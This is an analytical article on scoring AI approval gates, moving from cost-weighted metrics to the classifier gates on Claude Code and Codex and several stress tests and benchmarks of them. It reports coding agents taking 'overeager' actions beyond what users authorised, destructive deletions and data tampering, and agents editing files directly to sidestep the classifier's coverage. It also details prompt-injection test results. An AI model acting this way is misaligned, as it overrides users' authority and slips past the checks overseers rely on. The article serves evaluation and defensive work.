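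The last complaint is only roughly right. The formula adds the two errors with equal weight, but each wrongful approval also removes one correct refusal. Among gates that face the same requests and have the same score $F$, each extra wrongful approval is therefore matched by $(2-F)/F$ fewer wrongful refusals. The implied cost ratio of a wrongful approval to a wrongful refusal is 1 for a perfect gate, 2.8 for one that scores 0.52 like gate B, and 11.5 for one that scores 0.16 like gate A. This ratio depends on the gate's score, not on how much harm each error does.

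If approval is the positive class, the implied cost ratio becomes $F/(2-F)$, which cannot exceed 1. This is why approving everything scores highest in the table. An F1 score for a gatekeeper means little unless the evaluator states which decision was the positive class.

A weighted version, F-beta, can give more weight to catching forbidden requests. But the beta needed to imply a ratio of 36 depends on the gate's score, and is about 4.2 for a gate that scores 0.5 and about 2.5 for one that scores 0.2. Marwah's team notes that people seldom use F-beta because the right weight isn't obvious.

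F1 does have a use in security monitoring, where low precision wastes analysts' time, and Marwah and colleagues consider it effective when the two errors cost about the same. For other cases they propose a cost score:

$$\text{cost score} = \left(\frac{1}{\text{precision}} - 1\right)\text{recall} + \frac{A}{R}\,(1 - \text{recall})$$

This score is the cost of all errors per forbidden request, in multiples of $R$. When errors had unequal costs, choosing the threshold by this score instead of F1 cut costs by 49% on average across five security datasets, and by 86% in the best case. A threshold chosen to minimise cost should lead to lower costs, so the size of the saving is more informative than the fact that there was one.

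### The area under the ROC curve

The metrics so far judge a gate at one threshold. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, judges the scores behind it:

$$\text{AUC} = \int_0^1 (1-a)\,dr$$

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the share of forbidden requests that the gate catches, averaged over every wrongful refusal rate from 0 to 100%. It is also the probability that a random forbidden request scores higher than a random legitimate one. It is 1 when the scores separate the two groups perfectly and 0.5 when they do no better than chance.

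Half of that average comes from operating points at which the gate refuses most legitimate requests, and hardly any owner would use those. When two ROC curves cross, the gate with the larger area may therefore be worse at every threshold anyone would choose. Curves often cross. In a 1998 comparison of classifiers that Hand cites, only one of ten datasets had a classifier that was best at every operating point.

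Hand's main objection is more fundamental. Suppose we draw a request at random and use the gate's own score for it as the threshold. Suppose also that the costs are the ones for which that threshold is best, scaled so that $A + R = 1$. If the scores are calibrated, the gate's expected cost, averaged over all such draws, is

$$2b(1-b)(1-\text{AUC})$$

AUC averages over cost ratios, but each gate's own scores determine which ratios count. Suppose 1% of requests are forbidden and two gates are both calibrated. The first gives half of all requests a 0.5% chance of being forbidden and the other half 1.5%, so its AUC averages over cost ratios of 199 and 66. The second gives nine tenths of requests a 0.1% chance and the rest 9.1%, so its AUC mostly reflects a ratio of 999 and otherwise one of about 10. Hand compares this to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on each person's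 height.

Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses one spread of cost ratios for every gate. An evaluator with an opinion about the costs should supply the spread. Otherwise, the default is a Beta(2,2) distribution over $R/(A+R)$, a bell-like curve centred on equal costs. It gives less than 1% of its weight to cost ratios above 19. For a gate that guards against rare and serious harms, the default H measure is therefore consistent but barely measures performance at the cost ratios that matter.

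Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, defend AUC against Hand's argument. They say that AUC has the same meaning for every model when it is used to measure ranking, and that Hand's argument concerns only its use as a measure of decisions. They also reject Hand's assumption that the owner always picks the best threshold for the costs, because owners may not know how to, and the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on the next. If the threshold is instead the score of a randomly chosen request, whatever the costs, and $R/(A+R)$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, then expected cost falls linearly as AUC rises, and the distribution of cost ratios is the same for every model.

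The mathematics is sound, but it assumes an owner who sets the threshold without looking at the costs. At a base rate of 1%, and with costs scaled so that $A + R = 2$, a perfect ranking would have an expected cost of 0.490 under this interpretation, and random scores would have 0.500. The two are close because nearly all of the cost comes from the arbitrary thresholds. Few people run a gate this way, so the second defence shows that AUC is consistent but gives an owner little reason to rely on it. The first defence is stronger, and it supports using AUC to check whether a model's scores contain useful information before anyone chooses a threshold.

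Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) later drew a procedure from the dispute. The evaluator works out how the owner will choose the threshold, given what the owner will know about costs and base rates, and then compares expected losses under that method.

Some gates output only yes or no, so they have no scores to rank. If straight lines join such a gate's single operating point to the (0,0) and (1,1) corners of the ROC plot, the area under them equals the gate's balanced accuracy. Gate A's "AUC" calculated this way would be 0.925.

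### Brier score and log loss

These two metrics also use the scores, but they require the scores to be probabilities and penalise them for being wrong. Let $p$ be the gate's estimate that a request is forbidden, and let $y$ be 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Then, averaging over requests,

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{mean of } (y-p)^2$$

$$\text{log loss} = -\,\text{mean of } \big[\,y\ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

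Lower is better for both metrics. Each is an average of expected cost over a spread of cost ratios that is the same for every gate. Flores and colleagues trace this result to work from 1966. The calculation assumes that the owner treats the gate's probabilities as accurate and applies the threshold $R/(A+R)$.

The Brier score spreads its weight evenly over decision thresholds from 0 to 1. Half of the weight therefore falls where a wrongful refusal is worse than a wrongful approval, and only about 4% falls where a wrongful approval is 20 to 200 times worse than a wrongful refusal. Log loss spreads its weight evenly over the logarithm of the cost ratio, so ratios from 10 to 100 count as much as ratios from 1 to 10. The difference shows up in confident mistakes. If a gate gives a forbidden request a 1% probability of being forbidden, the Brier penalty is 0.980 and the log penalty is 4.6. At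 0.01%, the Brier penalty rises only to 0.9998, but the log penalty doubles to 9.2, and at zero it is infinite.

Log loss is therefore the better choice if wrongful approvals may do great harm and nobody knows how much. The Brier score suits errors of broadly similar size. Both can make a poor model look good when forbidden requests are rare. If 1% of requests are forbidden, a model that gives every request a 1% probability of being forbidden has a Brier score of 0.0099, which looks excellent although the model can't tell any two requests apart. One remedy is to rescale the score so that a naive baseline like this gets 0% and a perfect model gets 100%.

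### Scoring over a plausible range of costs

Flores and colleagues sort these metrics by whether the owner can decide each request separately or has a fixed quota, as a hospital does with intensive-care beds. They also sort them by whether the evaluator knows the threshold when choosing between models.

| | Separate decisions | Fixed quota of K |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold known** | Net benefit, or accuracy if the errors are equally bad | Precision or recall among the top K |
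| **Threshold uncertain** | Brier score, log loss | AUC, area under the precision-recall curve |

AUC belongs with quotas because when the owner will act on the top K cases, whatever K turns out to be, only the order of the scores matters. A gatekeeper usually decides each request separately, and its owner is often unsure of the costs, so it would belong in the bottom left cell.

Researchers use the metrics in that cell least. Flores's team surveyed 2024 conference papers and found Brier scores and log loss in fewer than 15% of papers overall and fewer than 5% at ICML, a machine-learning conference. AUC was the second most common metric, after accuracy, at ICML and at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, and the most common at CHIL, a health conference. The team concludes that most evaluations don't match how people will use the models. Because the survey only counted metrics,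 this conclusion also depends on the team's view of a typical deployment.

Using the Brier score everywhere would not solve the problem, because much of its weight falls on cost ratios that nobody believes. Medical statisticians made this objection in 2017. Flores and colleagues respond with versions of both scores that average only over thresholds between a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$:

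$$\text{bounded Brier score} = \frac{1}{u-l}\Big[\text{mean of }(y-\hat p)^2 - \text{mean of }(y-\hat y)^2\Big]$$

Here $\hat p$ and $\hat y$ are $p$ and $y$ with any value below $l$ raised to $l$ and any value above $u$ lowered to $u$. If every plausible threshold is below 5%, distinguishing a probability of 40% from one of 90% therefore does not improve a gate's score.

One test used predictions of breast cancer risk. Doctors may offer the preventive drug tamoxifen to women whose risk is high enough, but published thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%. The test compared two logistic regressions with two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The training of one XGBoost model was adjusted for a 2% threshold.

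| Model | AUC | Brier score | Bounded Brier score (1.66% to 3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, without breast density | 0.601 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| Logistic, with breast density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost, adjusted for 2% | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.000545 |

The adjusted model has by far the worst ordinary Brier score but the best bounded Brier score, which is about 18% lower than those of the other models. Selecting by AUC would have led to a logistic model. The ranking stayed the same when the team moved the limits moderately.

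An evaluator who uses a range of cost ratios still has to choose how to weight the ratios within it. Suppose the cost ratio for gates A and B lies between 20 and 200, with costs scaled so that $A + R = 1$. Spreading the weight evenly over the threshold gives an average cost per 10,000 requests of 30.9 for A and 31.8 for B, which is almost a tie. Spreading it evenly over the logarithm of the ratio gives 23.7 and 31.3, which makes A clearly better. An evaluator who gets different answers from the two weightings should report both.

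### NIST's cost function for speaker recognition

Some official evaluations publish their weights. NIST (2024) set out the rules for a test in which a system has to decide whether a given person is speaking in a recording. The main metric starts from a detection cost function:

$$C = C_{\text{miss}}\,P_{\text{target}}\,P_{\text{miss}} + C_{\text{FA}}\,(1-P_{\text{target}})\,P_{\text{FA}}$$

$P_{\text{miss}}$ is the rate at which the system fails to recognise the right person, and $P_{\text{FA}}$, the false alarm rate, is the rate at which it mistakes someone else for that person. In a system that used voice to authorise account access, these would be the wrongful refusal rate and the wrongful approval rate. $P_{\text{target}}$ is the assumed share of recordings that contain the right person.

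Both costs are 1, which looks like a cost ratio of 1, and it is. But NIST sets $P_{\text{target}}$ at 0.01 and then at 0.005. After dividing by the cost of the better of two trivial systems, one that always says yes and one that always says no, the function becomes

$$P_{\text{miss}} + \beta\,P_{\text{FA}}$$

with $\beta$ equal to 99 in the first case and 199 in the second. The headline metric is the average of the two results. A system that misses 5% of targets and raises false alarms on 0.1% of other recordings scores 0.149 at the first setting, and a score of 1 is no better than always saying no.

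These weights suit a search for one voice among many. If a bank used them for a telephone gate where only 1% of callers were impostors, a $\beta$ of 99 would imply that a wrongful approval is 9,801 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Publishing the formula lets the bank notice this and choose its own values.

NIST also fixes the threshold in advance for each $\beta$, so a system with good but miscalibrated scores is penalised for its poor decisions. A second figure gives the cost at the best possible threshold, and the gap between the two is the extra cost of using the fixed threshold.

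According to *NIST SRE24 Deeper Analysis* (Odyssey 2026), the 2024 test is still the latest in the series. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 teams took part. It also reports that the test used new cost parameters, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of earlier years. The cost function is also used outside NIST. TidyVoice's *Evaluation Plan*, for a 2026 challenge, uses it as a secondary metric with both costs set to 1 and a target share of 0.01.

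### One error rate at a fixed value of the other

Face recognition tests handle the weighting differently. Patrick Grother, who runs NIST's tests, says in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that a single percentage cannot express an algorithm's accuracy. NIST therefore sets each algorithm's threshold to produce the same false match rate (wrongful approvals at an access gate) and compares the false non-match rates (wrongful refusals). Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that, in a 2026 update covering more than 350 algorithms, one company had a false non-match rate of 0.0108 at a false match rate of 0.000001, which placed it 112th in a category using border photographs.

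The metric is the wrongful refusal rate $r$ at the threshold where the wrongful approval rate $a$ equals a chosen value. It has no single implied cost ratio. At a base rate of 1%, suppose that cutting wrongful approvals by 0.1 percentage points would add 0.2 points of wrongful refusals at one gate and 2 points at another. The chosen value of $a$ is then the best setting for the first gate only if the cost ratio is 198, and for the second only if it is 1,980. Hand's complaint about AUC applies here too, since the implied ratio varies with the gate. The metric is defensible when someone outside the comparison has decided how many wrongful approvals are tolerable.

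NIST has made that decision for logins to US government services. Its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) finalised the draft cap of 1 false match in 10,000 and added that false non-matches should stay below 5%. The stated reason for putting false matches first is that a rejected user can often try again or log in another way, which makes $R$ small. The ranking above uses a false match rate 100 times lower, and it could change at the cap because ROC curves can cross. A buyer who needs to meet the cap should therefore ask for results at 1 in 10,000.

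How much a retry helps depends on why the first attempt failed. If failures were independent, a 5% rejection rate would fall to 0.25% after two attempts. But NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes some false non-matches to poor lighting of dark-skinned faces and to cameras not adjusted for very tall or short people. In those cases the same person may fail every time, so a low average rejection rate can hide a few users who are almost always rejected.

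False match rates also differ between groups, even with good photographs. NIST fixes the overall rate for each algorithm and then publishes the best and worst rates by age, sex and region of birth. The login guidelines require every demographic group to meet the 1 in 10,000 cap, with one fixed threshold for everybody. The group with the most false matches therefore determines the threshold, and members of other groups may be wrongly refused more often than meeting the cap for their own group would require.

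## Approval gates for coding agents at Anthropic and OpenAI

One bad command from a coding agent can delete a database or publish a password. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex at first asked the user to approve risky actions. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and it warns of approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop reading them. Other users switched the prompts off. In spring 2026 each company released a gatekeeper that decides on these actions in the user's place, called auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex.

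### Which actions the gates review

Auto mode's classifier reviews only some of what the agent does. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code first applies the user's rules for allowing or denying particular actions, but suspends allow rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run. It then approves file reads and most edits inside the project folder without a check. Anthropic reasons that developers can review those edits through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project, go to the classifier.

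The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a yes or no without any reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Actions it allows will run. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons step by step about the same material and makes the final decision. The second stage can therefore only turn refusals into approvals, so it reduces wrongful refusals and adds wrongful approvals. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions. They don't receive the agent's own explanations, which might lead the classifier to approve an action it should block, or the output of its tools, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker.

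After a refusal, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task. After repeated blocks, the system falls back to asking the user, which works only if the user is present. In March 2026, Claude Code ended an unattended run at that point, but according to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working.

Codex starts in a sandbox, an isolated area where the agent can edit certain folders but can't use the network by default. Actions the sandbox permits run without review. When the agent needs to do something outside the sandbox, a second agent decides whether to allow it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer gets the exact request and a condensed transcript that includes tool output, and it can look up missing context. If it denies the request, Codex tells the main agent to find a materially safer route or stop and ask the user. Three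 denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, end the main agent's turn.

Both gates thus let through, without scrutiny, a large class of actions that their designers consider safe. An evaluator can count those actions as approvals or leave them out, and the choice can change an error rate severalfold.

### Anthropic's two stages

In March 2026 Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for the full pipeline. The "overeager" actions in the table are real cases where the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

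| | Wrongful refusals (10,000 real tool calls) | Wrongful approvals (52 real overeager actions) | Wrongful approvals (1,000 synthetic data leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

On real actions, the second stage lowers the wrongful-refusal rate by 8.1 percentage points and raises the wrongful-approval rate by 10.4 points. By the break-even formula given earlier, at a base rate of 0.1% the first stage alone is the better gate only if a wrongful approval is more than about 780 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. At a base rate of 1%, the threshold is about 77 times.

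A ratio of 780 may be reasonable here because a wrongful refusal does very little harm. Anthropic says that the agent usually needs only a single retry. If a retry wastes 30 seconds, 780 of them waste six and a half hours, and losing a production database is far worse than that delay. But many overeager actions do much less damage, and refusals add up at a rate of 8.5%. A session would reach the limit of twenty blocks after an average of about 235 legitimate actions, compared with about 5,000 at a rate of 0.4%. The first stage alone would bring back many of the prompts that auto mode was meant to remove.

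The full pipeline is easier to justify when the alternative is no gate. At a base rate of 0.1%, it refuses about five legitimate actions for every forbidden one it stops, so it is worth having if a wrongful approval is more than about five times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Anthropic considers the 17% a substantial improvement for users who had turned off the prompts, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully checked every action.

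That 17% is the least reliable figure in the table, because it comes from 9 misses in 52 and has a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of misses in 52, since 3 would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%. It may be an average over repeated runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it. The break-even ratio depends on the difference between the two rates, which is five or six actions. A 95% confidence interval for that difference puts the ratio at a base rate of 0.1% between about 375 and 1,700.

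The interval also doesn't account for how Anthropic collected the 52 actions. They come from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on this set and used it to help decide what the classifier should read. Results on new actions may well be worse, as they were for Huang's screening test.

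In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The 0.4% figure comes from a larger sample, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the 10,000 tool calls in its denominator include file reads and edits that skip the classifier. If half of the calls skipped it, the wrongful refusal rate among the actions the classifier judged would be 0.8%.

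### OpenAI's approval rates

OpenAI is more open about its denominator. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's internal use of Auto-review with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer route after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three.

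Seven denials are 0.97% of the reviewed actions but only 0.07% of all actions, so OpenAI reports two approval rates, 99.1% for reviewed actions and 99.93% overall. The overall rate measures how rarely developers encounter a denial. It is a poor measure of the reviewer, because OpenAI could raise it by widening the sandbox. If only 360 of the 10,000 actions needed review and the reviewer denied the same share of them, the overall approval rate would rise to about 99.97%. The reviewer would be no better, and any forbidden actions among the 360 no longer reviewed would run unchecked.

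Neither figure is a wrongful refusal rate, since an approval rate doesn't depend on which requests the gate approved. Suppose that 5 of the 720 reviewed actions were forbidden. A gate that denied all 5 and 2 legitimate actions would have an approval rate of 99.03%, and so would a gate that approved all 5 and denied 7 legitimate actions. The wrongful refusal rate would be 0.28% for the first gate and 0.98% for the second, even though the second approved every forbidden action.

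OpenAI's usability test comes closer to measuring wrongful refusals, because it compared Auto-review's decisions with requests that users had approved. But a denial in that test is a wrongful refusal only if the user was right to approve the request, and Trębacz and colleagues built Auto-review partly because some users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences.

For wrongful approvals, OpenAI relied on synthetic test cases, since dangerous actions are rare in its own traffic. It reports the share that the reviewer caught. The corresponding wrongful approval rates are:

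| Test | Wrongful approvals |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Prompt injection, three categories of attack | 0.7% |
| Prompt injection, all categories | 9.8% |
| MonitoringBench (hard version), counted by whole run | 3.9% |

Prompt injection is an attempt to hijack an agent through text it reads. The rate in the third row is 14 times the rate in the second because it also counts destructive deletions and data tampering. OpenAI says that the reviewer mostly let these through because they weren't serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed. In that case, many of the actions were not forbidden, and someone should correct the labels before quoting either rate.

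The last row counts a run as caught if the reviewer would reject at least one of its actions. This is an easy standard to meet when a run contains several harmful actions. A reviewer that caught only 28% of harmful actions would still catch 96% of runs containing ten each, if its misses were independent.

OpenAI measured its 9.7% on synthetic overeager actions and Anthropic measured its 17% on real ones, so the lower figure does not show that Auto-review is the safer gate. Anthropic's rate falls to 5.7% on synthetic cases, though those cases test for data leaks rather than overeagerness.

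### A stress test with ambiguous instructions

An independent test found far worse results for auto mode. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 prompts for four kinds of task in software operations, such as tidying old code branches or cancelling a job. Each prompt made the user's aim clear but could leave open which objects the agent should touch, how many, or how risky the change was. The agent made 253 changes, and the researchers judged whether each stayed within what the user had authorised.

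Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the study's overall counts, and together with the published rates they imply this breakdown:

| | Went to the classifier | Skipped it | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions | 91 | 51 | 142 |
| Of these, approved | 64 | 51 | 115 |
| Wrongful approval rate | 70.3% | 100% | 81.0% |
| Legitimate actions | 69 | 42 | 111 |
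| Of these, refused | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Wrongful refusal rate | 31.9% | 0% | 19.8% |

The actions that skipped the classifier were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode approves automatically. Including them raises the wrongful approval rate from 70.3% to 81.0% and lowers the wrongful refusal rate from 31.9% to 19.8%. The left-hand column is the right one for judging the classifier, and the right-hand column for judging auto mode as a whole. The study's abstract gives both 81.0% and 31.9%, so it is easy to quote them together, but doing so combines the worse figure from each column.

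An agent can sometimes get the same result by editing a file as by running a command that the classifier would have checked, which leaves a gap in the classifier's coverage. Ji and colleagues found that agents often edited files directly when the command-line tool they expected was missing, so the size of the gap depends partly on the test environment and may be smaller on a machine with the usual tools installed.

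Anthropic's 17% and the stress test's 81.0% can both be right, because the two tests used very different forbidden actions. Anthropic's were bad enough for someone to notice and object. Those in the stress test were close to something the user had authorised, which is where Anthropic had already found its classifier to be weakest. Ji and colleagues also attribute the difference to the workload. If half of a developer's forbidden actions resembled one set and half the other, auto mode's wrongful approval rate would be about 49%, but nobody has published the real mix.

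What is forbidden may also differ between the two tests. Anthropic allows edits inside the project because the developer can undo them, but in the stress test such an edit is a violation if it goes beyond what the user authorised. An owner who agrees with Anthropic's policy would not regard all 51 unchecked edits as errors.

The classifier's wrongful refusal rate also varied with the wording of the prompts. According to Machine Heart, it rose from 9.2% for tasks on low-risk development systems to 34.8% for tasks on high-impact shared ones. An owner who works mostly on one kind of system would learn little from the average rate.

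About 56% of the actions in the stress test were forbidden, which can't be typical of ordinary coding. But the base rate varies with how people write their instructions. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, a later benchmark, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran five combinations of agent and model on deliberately vague instructions, with no gate. In the runs where the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went too far 55.8% to 67.8% of the time. At a base rate of 50%, the break-even ratio between Anthropic's two stages would be 0.78, so the first stage alone would be the better gate even if the two errors were equally bad. That calculation uses the error rates from March, which the stress test gives good reason to doubt for instructions this vague.

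### Comparing auto mode with human approval

A gate that wrongly approves many actions can still be better than the person it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Each did a coding task in a test environment, knowing they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the study recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

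| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so they would also have made a poor backup. Extra reviewers can also do harm. In one test in *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a second automated reviewer prevented one wrongful approval but vetoed 171 lawful requests.

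The experiment supports the idea of approval fatigue. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Figures from ordinary use also support it. Users approved 97% of permission prompts by August, but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. People evidently do reject requests when they are rare and require a real decision.

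With this many testers, chance can't explain the gap, but it may not be as large in real work. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would not have lost any code or data by making a mistake, and developers may read prompts more carefully when their own database is at risk. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the test didn't cover the doubtful cases in which auto mode does badly. Anthropic doesn't say how many distinct commands it used. If there were only a few, the 89% would reflect those commands more than dangerous commands in general.

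The larger omission is a wrongful refusal rate. The study reports how often the testers and auto mode stopped a dangerous command but not how often either refused a harmless one, so a gate that refused everything would have scored 100%. The missing rate could change which gate is better. Suppose the base rate is 0.1% and auto mode wrongly refuses 0.4 percentage points more legitimate actions than a person does. Auto mode is then better if a wrongful approval is more than about 5 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, even if the person's time is given no value. If the difference were 31.9 points, the wrongful refusal rate in the stress test, a wrongful approval would have to be more than 420 times as bad. The first case seems much closer to ordinary coding, so auto mode probably does beat a tired reviewer, but the experiment alone can't establish that.

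Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the test used attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, so the classifier is unlikely to have simply learned the examples. But stricter settings alone could also lower the miss rate, and Anthropic's article again gives no wrongful refusal rate from before or after the change.

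Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, include a denial. It treats this as evidence that auto mode is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but the figure supports neither claim because nobody has said which denials were correct. If auto mode wrongly refuses 0.4% of legitimate actions, a session with 26 such actions has a 10% chance of at least one denial even if the agent never attempts anything forbidden.

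Another comparison used real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Because these are shares of flagged sessions rather than all sessions, auto mode's share could be lower simply because the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in that mode. Users also chose their own mode, and those who approve actions manually may do riskier work.

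### No successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic's article also reports a prompt injection test by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, which built 72 attack scenarios and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode.

If the attempts were independent, the upper 95% limit on the true success rate $p$ would be the value at which 720 failures in a row have a 5% chance:

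$$(1-p)^{720} = 0.05$$

This gives about 0.42%, but ten runs of one scenario are not independent tests. If an attack fails once because the model recognises it, the other nine runs will probably fail for the same reason. The repeated runs measure how reliably the model resists that scenario but provide little evidence of how it would handle a new one. If every scenario always succeeded or always failed, the test would in effect have 72 observations, and the limit would be 4.1%, about ten times higher.

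The right figure probably lies between these extremes. A standard approximation divides the number of attempts by $1 + 9\rho$, where $\rho$ measures how alike the ten runs of a scenario are, from 0 for independent runs to 1 for identical ones. At $\rho = 0.5$, the 720 attempts are equivalent to about 131 independent ones, and the limit is 2.3%. Evaluators can't estimate $\rho$ from a test in which no attempt succeeded. Running three Claude models on the same scenarios does little to tighten the limit, because it adds attempts but no new scenarios. An evaluator with a fixed budget can get a tighter limit on new attacks by writing more scenarios and repeating each one less often.

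Even the 4.1% holds only if future attacks resemble the 72. The attackers optimised these scenarios against an older Claude model, and an attacker who optimised against the current one might do better.

The zero also shows very little about auto mode, because it mainly reflects how well the models resist these attacks. Without any gate, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the gate had almost nothing to stop.

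The Codex results measure the effect of a gate more clearly, although Codex did worse overall. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) with full access and 42 of 720 (5.83%) with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. Anthropic commissioned the test and notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the result.

### A later test of both errors

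The most recent independent figures for auto mode, from October 2026, cover both errors. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, argue that gates like auto mode can miss what a command will do because they judge it by its text. For example, the same standard command to clear out old build files may delete only those files in one project but delete the source code in another, because it runs a script that differs between the projects.

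They tested this with 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so refusing the twin's command was always wrong. They also used 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark in which an ordinary development request leads to harm if the agent carries it out carelessly.

| | Harm on SABER | Harm on hidden-harm tasks | Safe twins blocked |
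|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 19.7% | 71.6% | n/a |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper, inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

Caper, Wu and colleagues' own gate, runs each command in an isolated container, records what changed, and gives a language model a short report of the effects. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves and reverses them otherwise. The last two rows of the table are for the same agent, surrounding software and judging model, so the large drop in harm came from better information. Caper also blocked fewer safe twins, so the extra evidence reduced both kinds of error.

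The harm rates are shares of all the dangerous tasks, including those in which the agent never attempted anything harmful, so they don't measure how often the gate wrongly approves an action. On SABER, about 80% of tasks ended without harm even when there was no gate. A harm rate of 14.8% therefore doesn't mean that auto mode catches 85% of forbidden actions, because that 85% includes tasks in which the agent attempted nothing harmful.

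These figures also don't describe auto mode exactly as Anthropic ships it, because Wu and colleagues replaced its classifier model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and used an agent from another developer. The row without a gate comes from different surrounding software, which could account for some of the difference between the first two rows. The team built the hidden-harm tasks itself, and they involve exactly the sort of file changes that Caper records. Caper's advantage was smaller on SABER, which other researchers designed.

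Wu and colleagues left Codex out of the comparison. With Codex's default sandbox, Auto-review checks only requests to go beyond the workspace, and most of the harmful actions in these tasks happen inside the workspace. Codex would have allowed those actions without review, so its error rate would have mostly reflected where OpenAI draws the sandbox's boundary rather than the reviewer's judgement.

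## Tests that keep the action fixed and change the permission

The safe twins in the Caper test kept the command the same and changed what it did. Another kind of test keeps both the command and its effect the same and changes only whether anyone has authorised it. For example, a refund is legitimate while an employee has the authority to issue it, and forbidden once a manager has withdrawn that authority. A gate has to check the permission to get both cases right, because treating all refunds as risky, or all as harmless, gets one of them wrong.

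*Same Operation, Different Permission*, by Jing, Chen and colleagues, describes AuthorizationPairs, a benchmark built on this idea. One part has 50 scenarios on subjects such as invoices, medical records and software releases. Each scenario places the same operation, with the amount, recipient and other details unchanged, in four contexts, two legitimate and two forbidden. A gate that always approves gets half the contexts wrong, and so does one that always refuses. The two legitimate contexts often grant permission by different routes, such as a standing delegation and a handover from a colleague, so the test can also catch a gate that accepts one route and rejects the other.

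Three people with experience in security and access control labelled all 200 contexts independently, without seeing any model's answers. They agreed on 186 and settled the other 14 by discussion. If the gate approves, the operation runs in a local test environment, and separate checks confirm that the money moved or the file arrived.

The researchers tested eight gates on 160 of the contexts. Qwen3.5-27B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, and GPT-OSS Safeguard, an OpenAI model for applying written policies, made no mistakes. Qwen3Guard approved all 80 legitimate requests but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. It screens for harmful content, and a refund is unlikely to count as harmful no matter who ordered it.

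An evaluator can also score whole scenarios, giving credit only when all four decisions are right. Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model, got 84% of the contexts right when asked for a bare decision, but got all four right in only 22 of 40 scenarios. A gate that always gives the same answer gets half the decisions right but earns no credit under this score. However, the score counts one mistake in a scenario the same as three, and a wrongful approval the same as a wrongful refusal, so it can't replace the two error rates.

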